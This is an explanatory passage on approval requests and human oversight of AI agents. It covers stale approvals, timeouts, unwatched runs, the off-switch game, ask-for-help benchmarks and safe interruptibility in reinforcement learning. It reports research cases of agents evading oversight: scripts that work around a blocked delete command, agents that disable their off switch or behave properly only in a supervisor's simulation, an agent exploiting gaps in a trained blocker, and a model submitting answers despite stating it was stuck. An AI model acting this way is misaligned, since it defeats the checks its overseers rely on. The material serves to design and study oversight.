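A harness is safer if it gives each approval request its own identifier and rejects any answer whose identifier is unknown or already used. Joshi describes harnesses that instead keep one slot for the "current request". Suppose an engineer using such a harness taps "allow" on a phone with no signal, intending to approve the deletion of 37 accounts. By the time the phone reconnects, the harness has withdrawn that request and the agent has proposed deleting 400 accounts. The old tap would then approve the new deletion.

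Identifiers don't help if the code matches answers by position. When a LangGraph node asks several questions, the framework pairs them with saved answers in order. Suppose a node asks whether to delete the test accounts and then whether to delete their invoices, and the engineer answers yes to the first question. If the accounts are gone when the node runs again and the code skips that question, the framework applies the saved yes to the question about invoices. LangChain therefore tells developers never to skip or reorder a node's questions.

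A person can also approve future requests without meaning to. In OpenCode, another coding agent, Xia and colleagues replied "always" to one request to edit a file, and the harness saved a rule that allowed edits to any file. A separate policy reviewer checked only requests that still needed a person's approval, so it did not check the next edit, and an edit that the policy prohibited went through. This happened in all four runs with "always". In two runs with "once", the reviewer checked every later edit. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. In the case of the test accounts, a standing approval to "run database commands" would also let the agent delete every customer.

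### A restart becomes a refusal

While the request for the 37 accounts is open, the engineer's laptop restarts to install an update. According to Joshi, the closing process can then answer the open request with "cancel", which the harness treats as a refusal. When the run resumes, the model is told that the engineer refused, although the engineer may never have seen the request.

The harness can avoid this by storing the request's status and changing it to "refused" only when a person refuses. After the restart, it can reopen the request, or mark it as expired and tell the model that nobody refused. Joshi leaves open whether requests should survive a restart. Reopening the request saves the engineer from answering again, while expiry requires the agent to prepare a new one from current data. For a restart that takes two minutes, reopening seems better as long as the harness repeats its checks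 before acting.

The display can confuse the person in the same way. Joshi lists a chat that showed "Nothing running" while it was waiting for approval, and a helper agent that appeared to have failed when it was only waiting. An engineer who sees either may start the job again and end up with two runs working on the same accounts.

### When nobody answers

Of the five harnesses whose waiting behaviour Joshi noted, four wait indefinitely. AWS lists approval steps with no timeout as a common mistake, because the agent stalls whenever the reviewer is away. Joshi objects to denying a request after a timeout, because that answers for the person. A harness can address both concerns by letting the request expire and leaving the action undone, without recording that anyone refused it. This leaves five rules to choose from.

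| Rule | When it is defensible | For the test accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | Delay costs little, and the harness checks again before acting | Acceptable, since old test accounts do little harm |
| Refuse | The action has a deadline, or other work needs the run to end | The run ends and reports that it deleted nothing |
| Take a safe alternative | A reversible action gives most of the benefit | Move the accounts to a holding area for 30 days |
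| Pass to another person | Someone else has the authority and can see the same evidence | Ask the person responsible for the database |
| Proceed | The action is easy to reverse, delay does more harm, and a person agreed to the rule in advance | Not acceptable for permanent deletion |

Proceeding without an answer after five minutes might suit an agent that restarts a crashed web server. If the rule applied more widely, approval would become a formality, because an agent could get any action through by asking when no one was available to respond.

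A workflow can apply these rules in sequence. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and contacts a manager after 24, checking each time that the workflow is still waiting so that nobody is contacted about a request already settled. Another example on the same page lets the wait time out after seven days. AWS advises sending a timed-out request to a second reviewer or to management, or using a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

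Passing a request on can lead to conflicting answers. If the engineer refuses just as the manager approves, the harness needs a rule for which answer counts. Accepting the first answer and closing the request is simple, but then an approval counts even if a refusal arrives a second later. For a permanent deletion, a refusal that arrives before the command starts should override any approval.

### Runs that nobody is watching

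Joshi distinguishes watched runs, in which a person is present to answer, from unwatched ones. A nightly clean-up job that runs at 2 a.m., for example, has nobody to ask.

The harness should decide whether each run is watched based on the message that started it. Suppose the engineer chats with the agent in the afternoon and the nightly job posts into the same chat. If the harness marks the whole chat as watched, the job's approval request will go unanswered until morning, and the job may act with permissions the engineer granted while present. Under Joshi's rule, a run counts as watched only if a message that started it has the mark that the harness attaches to messages the person types.

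Messages that the harness writes need particular care because they can restart the agent when the person is away. For example, a notice that a usage limit has reset may arrive hours after the person left. Joshi would treat such messages as unwatched by default, with a short list of exceptions, such as a prompt that continues an interrupted run. A message that the engineer types during an unwatched run starts a new, watched run instead of steering the old one.

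Joshi sets out four defaults for unwatched runs:

- Full permissions need no setup, but a malicious web page could then steer the agent with full access to commands and the network.
- The agent may edit files in its project and run read-only commands, and the harness refuses anything that would need approval.
- The agent may do everything except what a checker flags as dangerous, which produces fewer refusals but could still let a malicious page send files away.
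- The agent works in a sandbox that can reach only listed websites, which is strong protection if someone maintains the list.

The second default fits the clean-up job best, though someone has to redesign the job so that it never needs an answer. It could list the accounts overnight and leave the deletion for a morning run that someone watches. It could also move accounts without paid orders to the holding area, if it has an allow rule for that one action.

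Crewroom passed the checklist item for these rules, which Joshi still tags as believed. The person's mark shows that a person started the run, but not that they are still there. If an engineer starts a job at 17:55 and goes home at 18:00, the run still counts as watched, so watched runs also need a rule for when no one answers.

### Refused, unanswered or withdrawn

The action stays undone whether a person refuses it, nobody answers, or the harness withdraws the request after a stop. The model's best next step is different in each case, so the harness should send a different message for each:

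| What happened | What the model should read | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer refused | "The engineer refused this deletion. It was not performed." | Drop it, or propose something that meets the objection |
| Nobody answered | "Nobody answered by 18:00. Nobody refused. The deletion was not performed." | Do other work, then report the open question |
| A stop withdrew the request | "The run was stopped before anyone answered. The deletion was not performed." | Wait for a new instruction |

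If a timeout looks like a refusal, the agent may abandon work the engineer wanted, and the log will show a decision nobody made. The agent may also mistake a refusal for a timeout, which gives it a reason to ask again, perhaps until someone gives in.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) distinguishes three responses to a tool's question: accept, decline, and cancel, which means the person dismissed the question. An expired request is none of these, so a harness needs another status for it. *Agent-First Tool API* also passes the approver's reason for a refusal back to the agent. In the example, the reason "three of these are paying customers" would let the agent propose the shorter list at once.

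A bare "denied" doesn't tell the model who or what refused the action, and Joshi warns that it invites retries and workarounds. For example, an agent that can't use the delete command might write a script that does the same thing. Joshi recommends naming the source of the refusal, such as a person, a rule or the absence of anyone to ask, and forbidding workarounds where the prohibition is absolute. Whether models obey such wording is still unknown, so the harness has to check the script as strictly as the original command.

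## When an agent should ask for help

A question takes a person's time and attention, and it is useful only if the answer might change what the agent does. If an engineer would approve every deletion, asking only adds delay. To decide when an agent should ask, a designer has to compare three choices: the agent acts without asking, doesn't act, or proposes the action and lets a person decide.

### The off-switch game

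*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how much the action is worth to them.

The paper analyzes when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The same arithmetic gives the value of an approval request. Let U be the value of the action to the person, positive if it helps and negative if it harms, and let doing nothing be worth 0. E[ ] is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

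- Acting without asking is worth E[U].
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking a reviewer who always decides correctly is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the reviewer allows the action when U is positive and otherwise refuses it, which leaves 0.

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least max(E[U], 0), the better of the other two choices. If asking has no downside of its own and the reviewer is perfect, asking can't make things worse on average, and it is strictly better whenever the action might help but might also harm.

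Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 30 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so an agent with nobody to ask should do nothing and get 0. A perfect reviewer allows the action only when it would gain 10, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

In general, the benefit of asking is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (7 here) and the expected loss from the bad ones (9 here). By asking, an agent that would otherwise do nothing gets the gain, and one that would otherwise act avoids the loss.

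Waiting for a person's decision helps only if that decision depends on U, the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person allows the action with a fixed probability, whatever its value, waiting is never worth more than both acting and doing nothing. In the example, if the reviewer decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth −1, halfway between −2 for acting and 0 for doing nothing.

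### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the reviewer allows every good action but catches only a share r of the bad ones, the good actions still contribute 7 and the missed bad actions subtract 9(1 − r). Asking is therefore worth 7 − 9(1 − r), before subtracting the penalty for asking.

| Catch rate r | Value of asking | Compared with doing nothing (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | Better |
| 90% | 6.1 | Better |
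| 50% | 2.5 | Better |
| 22% | about 0 | Equal |
| 0% | −2.0 | Worse |

Asking is better than doing nothing only if the reviewer's catch rate, r, exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. Below that, the approval step does harm because the agent proposes an action it should have dropped and the reviewer approves it. If each question reduces the payoff by 1, r has to exceed 1/3.

Reviewers also refuse good actions. In this example, expected value falls by 0.7 for every 10% of good actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses, and by 0.9 for every 10% of bad actions that the reviewer wrongly allows. The two errors matter about equally here because good actions are common and bad ones do a lot of harm. For an action with a worse downside, wrong approvals would matter much more than wrong refusals.

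Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human differently. Their human is "noisily rational", which means that mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. The probability of allowing an action is

> 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic the person is. At β = 10, the person in the example allows 73% of the good actions and refuses 95% of the bad ones, which makes asking worth about 4.7. At β = 30, the figures are 58% and 73%, and asking is worth about 1.7. This model is kind to reviewers. Someone who clicks "allow" out of habit does so for large losses as well as small ones, and the catch rates that researchers have measured, which belong to the subject of alarm fatigue, are a better guide than the formula.

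The paper also shows what happens when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of waiting is then

> σ² × (how strongly the person's choice follows U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrides the robot)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's reliability. The second is what the robot would lose if the overrides came at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve and noisy-rationality assumptions. It finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

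The off-switch game has one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, the value of its action to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. An agent with database access nearly always has another source, so asking makes sense when it can't find the answer itself. For example, before it asks whether an account is real, it can check the account for orders, which is less disruptive than interrupting an engineer.

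### Ask, act or drop the action

With a price on questions, the choice depends on how likely the action is to be good. Call that probability p, the gain G, the loss L and the cost of a question c. For a reviewer who allows every good action and catches a share r of bad ones:

> act without asking if p is above 1 − c ÷ (rL)
>
> drop the action if p is below (c + (1 − r)L) ÷ (G + (1 − r)L)
>
> ask if p is in between

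With a gain of 10, a loss of 30 and a question that costs 1, the range in which asking is best looks like this:

| Catch rate | Drop the action below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 97% |
| 80% | 44% | 96% |
| 50% | 64% | 93% |

As reviewers get worse, the range of p that justifies a question narrows, mostly because its lower limit rises. An agent has less reason to propose a doubtful action when the reviewer is less likely to catch a bad one. If the catch rate falls below about 13%, no value of p justifies a question.

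The size of the loss matters just as much. Suppose the agent can move accounts to a holding area, so that a mistake loses 1 instead of 30. Even at p = 0.7, acting alone is now worth 6.7, and a perfect reviewer would raise that only to 7. That gain of 0.3 is too small to justify a question that loses 1. Making an action reversible can therefore remove the need to ask about it, which helps most in runs that nobody is watching.

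The formulas treat c and r as fixed, but alarm fatigue links them. A needless question takes a few seconds and can also lower the catch rate for later questions.

### Fixed rules and budgets

Most harnesses use rules of thumb instead of calculating any of this. Under one such rule, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), the agent escalates to a person if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the action would cost more than the agent may spend on its own.

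The three conditions are stand-ins for p and L. The first covers doubtful actions, and the other two cover actions where a mistake would cause a large loss. A single confidence threshold isn't enough, because the right threshold rises with the loss. If the reviewer is perfect and asking a question has a loss of 1, an agent should ask below 50% confidence when a mistake has a loss of 2, below 97% when the loss is 30, and below 99.9% when it is 1,000.

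Roitman's rule differs from the calculation in two ways. It sends every irreversible action to a person, however safe, including the e-mail that a customer is waiting for. This is defensible if nobody trusts the agent's estimate of p. The rule also has no lower limit, so an agent that is 95% sure an action is wrong wastes a person's attention by asking about it instead of dropping it.

The rule also needs something to enforce it. In Roitman's sample harness, each tool has a flag for whether it needs approval, and code checks the flag before the tool runs. The confidence condition is an instruction in the book's system prompt template to escalate when confidence is below a threshold. This relies on the model to estimate its own confidence and then follow the instruction.

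Rules about the action itself avoid that weakness. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives examples of rules that escalate a search containing credential or financial keywords, a shell command that would destroy files, or a payment above a set amount. The search and payment rules are "hard", so the harness applies them regardless of a model's output. The rule for shell commands adds a check by a language model. "Soft" rules only produce a warning signal that the system weighs along with the context. A hard rule works equally well when the agent is confident and wrong, but it covers only dangers that somebody listed. A keyword match on "password" will also flag harmless searches.

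Another approach fixes how often the agent may ask for help. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, although it hands difficult tasks to a stronger agent instead of a person. One gate measures uncertainty before the task starts, and a second measures it at every action. The first action with uncertainty above the threshold triggers the handover. The stronger agent receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps, and keeps control until the task ends.

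To set the thresholds, the designer chooses a target, say 10% of tasks, and runs the agent on reference tasks to find the score that only 10% of them exceed. For the second gate, *LEASH* uses each task's highest score because one uncertain step is enough for a handover. If the designer instead chose a threshold that 5% of individual steps exceed, about 64% of 20-step tasks would cross it at least once, assuming the steps' scores are independent.

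A question budget only requires ranking actions by uncertainty, so the scores don't have to be true probabilities. The budget lets the designer control how many questions the agent asks, but it doesn't limit the number of mistakes. If half the tasks on a bad day are dangerous, an agent with a threshold set to ask about 10% of tasks may proceed with many of the dangerous ones without asking.

The expected-value calculation needs calibrated confidence, not just a ranking. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the actions the agent gives a 90% chance of success do succeed. Suppose an agent estimates p at 0.99 in the earlier example when the true value is 0.7. It acts because its estimate is above the 97% limit. It expects to gain 9.6 but loses 2 on average. Asking a perfect reviewer would have earned a net 6 on average.

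*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) shows the same dependence more formally. A junior model keeps a running estimate of its chance of eventual success, updated from signals of uncertainty in its own output, and defers to a stronger model once deferring has the higher expected value. The paper derives a simple threshold for an agent that considers only the present choice, and a different one for an agent that also considers the rest of the task. Its bound on the losses depends on how well calibrated the running estimate is, and in simulation the method fails when calibration is poor. The paper treats whether the signals from current language models are calibrated enough as an empirical question.

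### A guarantee that survives bad confidence

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) offered a partial way around the calibration problem. It used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of options with a known error rate. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

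1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The system reads off the model's confidence in each letter.
3. It keeps every option whose confidence is above a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

To set the cut-off, Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and had people label the right step in each. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in that step. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method uses the 341st lowest of the 400 scores. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.20. It would then ask a question if its confidences were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one, but not if they were 0.90 and 0.05.

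In new scenarios of the same kind, the set contains the right step at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly off, because calibration measures how far off it is. For tasks with many steps, Ren and colleagues score each sequence by the correct step with the lowest model confidence, much as *LEASH* uses the most uncertain step.

Poor confidence estimates still mean more questions for the person. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, Google's PaLM-2L model chose the right plan 87% of the time and needed help in 67% of scenarios. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E regardless of content, also reached 87% in a test without the physical robot, but it needed help in 86% of scenarios.

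Even with the better model, the robot often asked for help. In a multi-step toy food sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method tuned to the same planning success asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. Without help, the robot completed only 38% of trials.

The guarantee has conditions that a coding agent would struggle to meet. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and they don't when an agent starts work on an unfamiliar codebase. The method also assumes that the person answers correctly. Finally, the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task 76% of the time.

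An 85% success rate is also an average over all scenarios. The method counts putting the wrong bowl in the microwave the same as placing a block on the wrong side of a bowl, so the 15% of failures could include most of the dangerous cases. Ren and colleagues' set of options doesn't account for how much harm each option could cause. A designer would have to add that, for instance by requiring approval for anything that could start a fire.

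### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions gives the best picture of how often an agent asks questions in everyday work. The study counted the agent's requests for clarification across 500,000 sessions, sorted by the complexity of the goal. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more often on complex tasks, but the agent's questions rose faster.

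Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. The pattern is consistent with that but is weak evidence for it, because an agent that asked at random moments, but more often in longer and harder tasks, would produce the same curve. Anthropic also notes that product features such as Plan Mode can affect the count.

Besides offering choices and seeking approval, the agent stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get missing credentials or access (12%). An agent can't go on without a password it needs, so asking for one takes no judgement. Deciding whether to ask about a vague request is harder because the agent could guess and carry on, and the study can't measure how often it did.

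People in the study interrupted the agent most often to supply missing context or a correction, which gives a rough hint about when an agent should ask for help. Some of these interruptions probably happened because the agent didn't ask a question it should have asked. In other cases, the person will have thought of the detail only after seeing the work.

Questions from the agent matter more as tasks get harder, because people check less. Some human involvement was present in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's API, and in 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Less involvement doesn't necessarily mean worse work, since among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the success rate on their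 hardest tasks doubled.

### Whether agents ask at the right moment

Usage data can't show which questions were needed, because judging that requires knowing in advance what the agent is missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI built 300 tasks in which the missing information is known. Half involve changing real software projects, and half involve writing SQL database queries.

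The designers took tasks that strong models could usually solve and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, calling each gap a blocker. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, such as a query about "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. The answers exist only in a hidden list, but the agent has a tool for asking a human, played by a language model. The model returns the answer if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

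The benchmark scores two things. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. The combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

> Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. An agent therefore can't get a high Ask-F1 by flooding the person with questions.

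Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if it succeeded at least once. The table compares runs in which the model had all the information with runs in which it had to ask.

| Model | SQL tasks passed: all information → had to ask | SQL recall / precision | Software tasks passed: all information → had to ask | Software recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 39% | 61% / 54% | 69% → 9% | 35% / 26% |
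| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 35% | 59% / 36% | 85% → 5% | 36% / 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 17% | 23% / 54% | 67% → 1% | 27% / 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% → 5% | 14% / 55% | 67% → 2% | 24% / 57% |

The paper's text gives slightly different best scores for the runs with questions, 38% on SQL and 12% on software. Either set of figures shows that models capable of doing the tasks mostly failed to find out what the tasks required.

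The drop looks steep partly because one unresolved blocker makes the whole task fail. If an agent resolves each blocker with probability 0.61, independently of the others, it resolves all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. In ordinary work a sensible guess is often good enough, so not asking will usually do less harm than it does in these tasks.

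The timing of questions also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the blockers when it had only the SQL task description and the tool for asking, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. Most gaps became apparent only after the work had started, so a harness that allows questions at the beginning and then runs unattended would miss them.

These scores describe models available in April 2026, and Trinh and colleagues report that training can improve the skill. The benchmark covers missing information but not dangerous actions, so an agent could score well by asking what "quick" means and still delete a database without asking first.

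### An agent that does not know it is wrong

The main objection to relying on an agent's own doubt is that a confidently wrong agent won't ask for help. In the off-switch game, the robot loses its reason to wait as its uncertainty disappears, even if its certainty is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent overconfident about the value of its actions "will be difficult to correct".

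In the paper's simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants gives it a stronger reason to wait but reduces the value it produces, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

*HiL-Bench* used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong beliefs. In 73% to 93% of their tool failures on SQL tasks, they called the right tool with the wrong parameters. Giving these models a way to ask for help changed little because they rarely detected that anything was missing.

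Claude Opus 4.6 failed in another way. In 45% of its runs that Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer instead of asking for help. The objection doesn't apply to these cases because the model had stated its doubt. A harness could scan the reasoning for such statements and hold the submission until a person has looked at it.

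The usual way to handle confident mistakes is to let a monitor raise the alarm. Roitman describes a monitor that vetoes any action that breaks a fixed condition, such as a ban on sending data to addresses outside an approved list, regardless of how confident the agent is.

A monitor can also reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. Suppose it flags 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, and the harness asks a reviewer only about flagged actions. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of the bad actions they see and allows all the good ones. Each question subtracts 1 from the payoff, and the gain and loss are 10 and 30 as before.

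| Policy | Value if 70% of actions are good | Value if 99% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2.00 | 9.60 |
| Ask about every action | 5.10 | 8.87 |
| Ask when the monitor raises an alarm | 4.17 | 9.71 |

Asking every time works best for risky actions. For routine actions, it is worse than never asking, and the monitor works better than either. This supports requiring approval for a short list of dangerous actions and using a monitor for the rest.

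The monitor's advantage disappears if it misses the same bad actions as the agent. If it flags only 20% of bad actions instead of 80%, the last figure in the table falls to 9.55, slightly below the figure for acting without asking. A second copy of the same model, reading the same history, may well make the same mistake as the first. A different kind of monitor, or one with information the agent lacks, is more likely to catch it.

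Some mistakes look correct to both an agent and a monitor that examine the same database. For example, a free-trial customer's account may look just like a test account, so neither has a reason to doubt deleting it. Only someone who knows the customer could object, and they need a reason to look. A rule that requires approval for every permanent deletion gives them one, but it also produces many needless requests.

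## How interruptions change what an agent learns

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which software scores an agent's behaviour and adjusts the agent to earn higher scores, called rewards. If an interrupted run receives a lower reward, training can teach the agent to avoid whatever led to the interruption. That might be the harmful action, but it might also be acting where someone could see, or asking a question that drew a person's attention.

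### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Sorting a box earns a reward of 0.6 and carrying one in earns 1, because carrying matters more. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so the trip earns nothing.

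Carrying is now worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per job, less than the 0.6 for sorting. A robot that learns from these rewards stays inside and sorts. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions have reversed the designer's priorities.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer chose the right rewards, and look for a way to stop interruptions from distorting them. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour and leaves the task as it was. The scheme has three parts:

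- I, a rule that gives the chance of an interruption in each situation, such as when a person presses a button
- a replacement policy, which chooses the agent's actions during the interruption, such as "return inside"
- θ, the probability that an interruption called for by the rule takes effect

The agent then picks each action with

> probability = θI × (probability under the replacement policy) + (1 − θI) × (probability under its own policy)

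An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any replacement policy, θ can rise towards 1 on some schedule that still lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. After many interruptions, the agent should choose actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

θ has to start below 1 because a robot that people always turn back at the door never learns what carrying a box is worth. The agent therefore sometimes ignores the button. In one schedule that the paper proves sufficient, θ is 1 − c/ln t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about one interruption in 14 after a million steps. A smaller c makes this rarer but slows exploration. Nobody should rely on such a button in an emergency, so the guarantee suits training where a missed stop does little harm.

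### The same trips under two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, and update it after every step:

> new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + value of the next action − old estimate)

Q-learning updates its estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent took it, while Sarsa uses the next action that was actually carried out.

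Suppose the robot already knows that, once outside, carrying a box earns 1 and returning empty-handed earns 0. Rain forces it to return. Going outside earns nothing in itself, so its estimated value is the average of the next-action values the robot has counted so far. (Each job is short, so the example leaves out discounting, which reduces the weight of later rewards.)

| Trip | What the robot did outside | Q-learning counts | Q-learning's estimate | Sarsa counts | Sarsa's estimate |
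|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dry | Carried a box | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, rain | Returned empty-handed | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3, dry | Carried a box | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4, rain | Returned empty-handed | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Sorting is worth 0.6, so after four trips the Sarsa robot prefers to stay inside, while the Q-learning robot still prefers to go out. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in general, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. They also fix Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate using the action the agent's own policy would have chosen. In this example, that action is carrying the box, so the estimate stays at 1.

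The software has to record the forced return as the action that ran. If it instead records that the robot chose "carry" and earned nothing, Q-learning lowers its estimate of carrying to 0.5 and the bias returns.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the record is also likely to introduce a bias. If a person stops a robot whenever it is about to fall off a ledge, the remaining runs near the ledge all end well, so the ledge looks safe.

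Safe interruptibility has two drawbacks. As long as the rain and the shutdowns continue, the Q-learning robot earns 0.5 per job when it could earn 0.6. The robot also doesn't learn why the person stopped it. If an engineer stops a safely interruptible agent because it is deleting real customers' accounts, and the reward doesn't count that harm, the agent will try to delete them again.

### Which methods learn to avoid interruptions

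Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the answer depends on the objective an algorithm optimises. Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to interruptions. They try variations of a policy and keep those that score well, so a variation that avoids the off switch's effects has an advantage.

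Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, modified | No | Yes |
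| Sarsa, ordinary | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the off switch alone also damaged themselves, both because they ignored changes to the agent's actions. A designer can get the right behaviour in both environments by choosing what to record. If the designer records the agent's drunken moves as effects of the environment, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

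A third experiment gave the agent a reason to deceive its supervisor. The agent could earn a reward of 2 by doing a real task properly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort the real task, which gave a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Agents trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's result arguably preferable, despite its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious.

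Many methods for training language models score whole runs and make the outputs in high-scoring runs more likely. In this respect they resemble evolution strategies more than Q-learning, although Langlois and Everitt did not test language models. If a run scores zero whenever a rule in the harness blocks a delete command, training could favour a script that deletes the same accounts without matching the rule.

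*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) summarises Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, which is to update an interrupted agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Some language-model training compares each run's reward with the average for a group of runs on the same task. If a stopped run were given the group's average, that run would not change the model. This removes the direct penalty for being stopped, but it has the same weakness as deleting the run, because nobody learns how the run would have ended.

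### A person blocks, then a program takes over

Sometimes an agent should learn from an interruption. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train agents to play Atari games without a single catastrophe, defined separately for each game. A person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

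After about four and a half hours, Saunders and colleagues trained an image classifier, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Today it would be called a monitor trained on approval decisions. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
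|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent repeat level 1, where it scored more points than on level 2. An early blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way. But after 16 million frames, the agent found it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost as high as it had been without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, then retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

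An agent that trains against a fixed monitor is in effect searching for the monitor's mistakes. The monitor's catch rate may therefore be lower after training than the rate measured before it.

Saunders and colleagues also tested penalties without blocking. Those agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even when the penalty exceeded anything they could gain. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot the penalty. As it went on learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting, at times reaching 0.3, and it had to repeat the mistake to relearn the penalty. Because of this forgetting, the blocker had to stay in place permanently.

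The main obstacle was human time:

> time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

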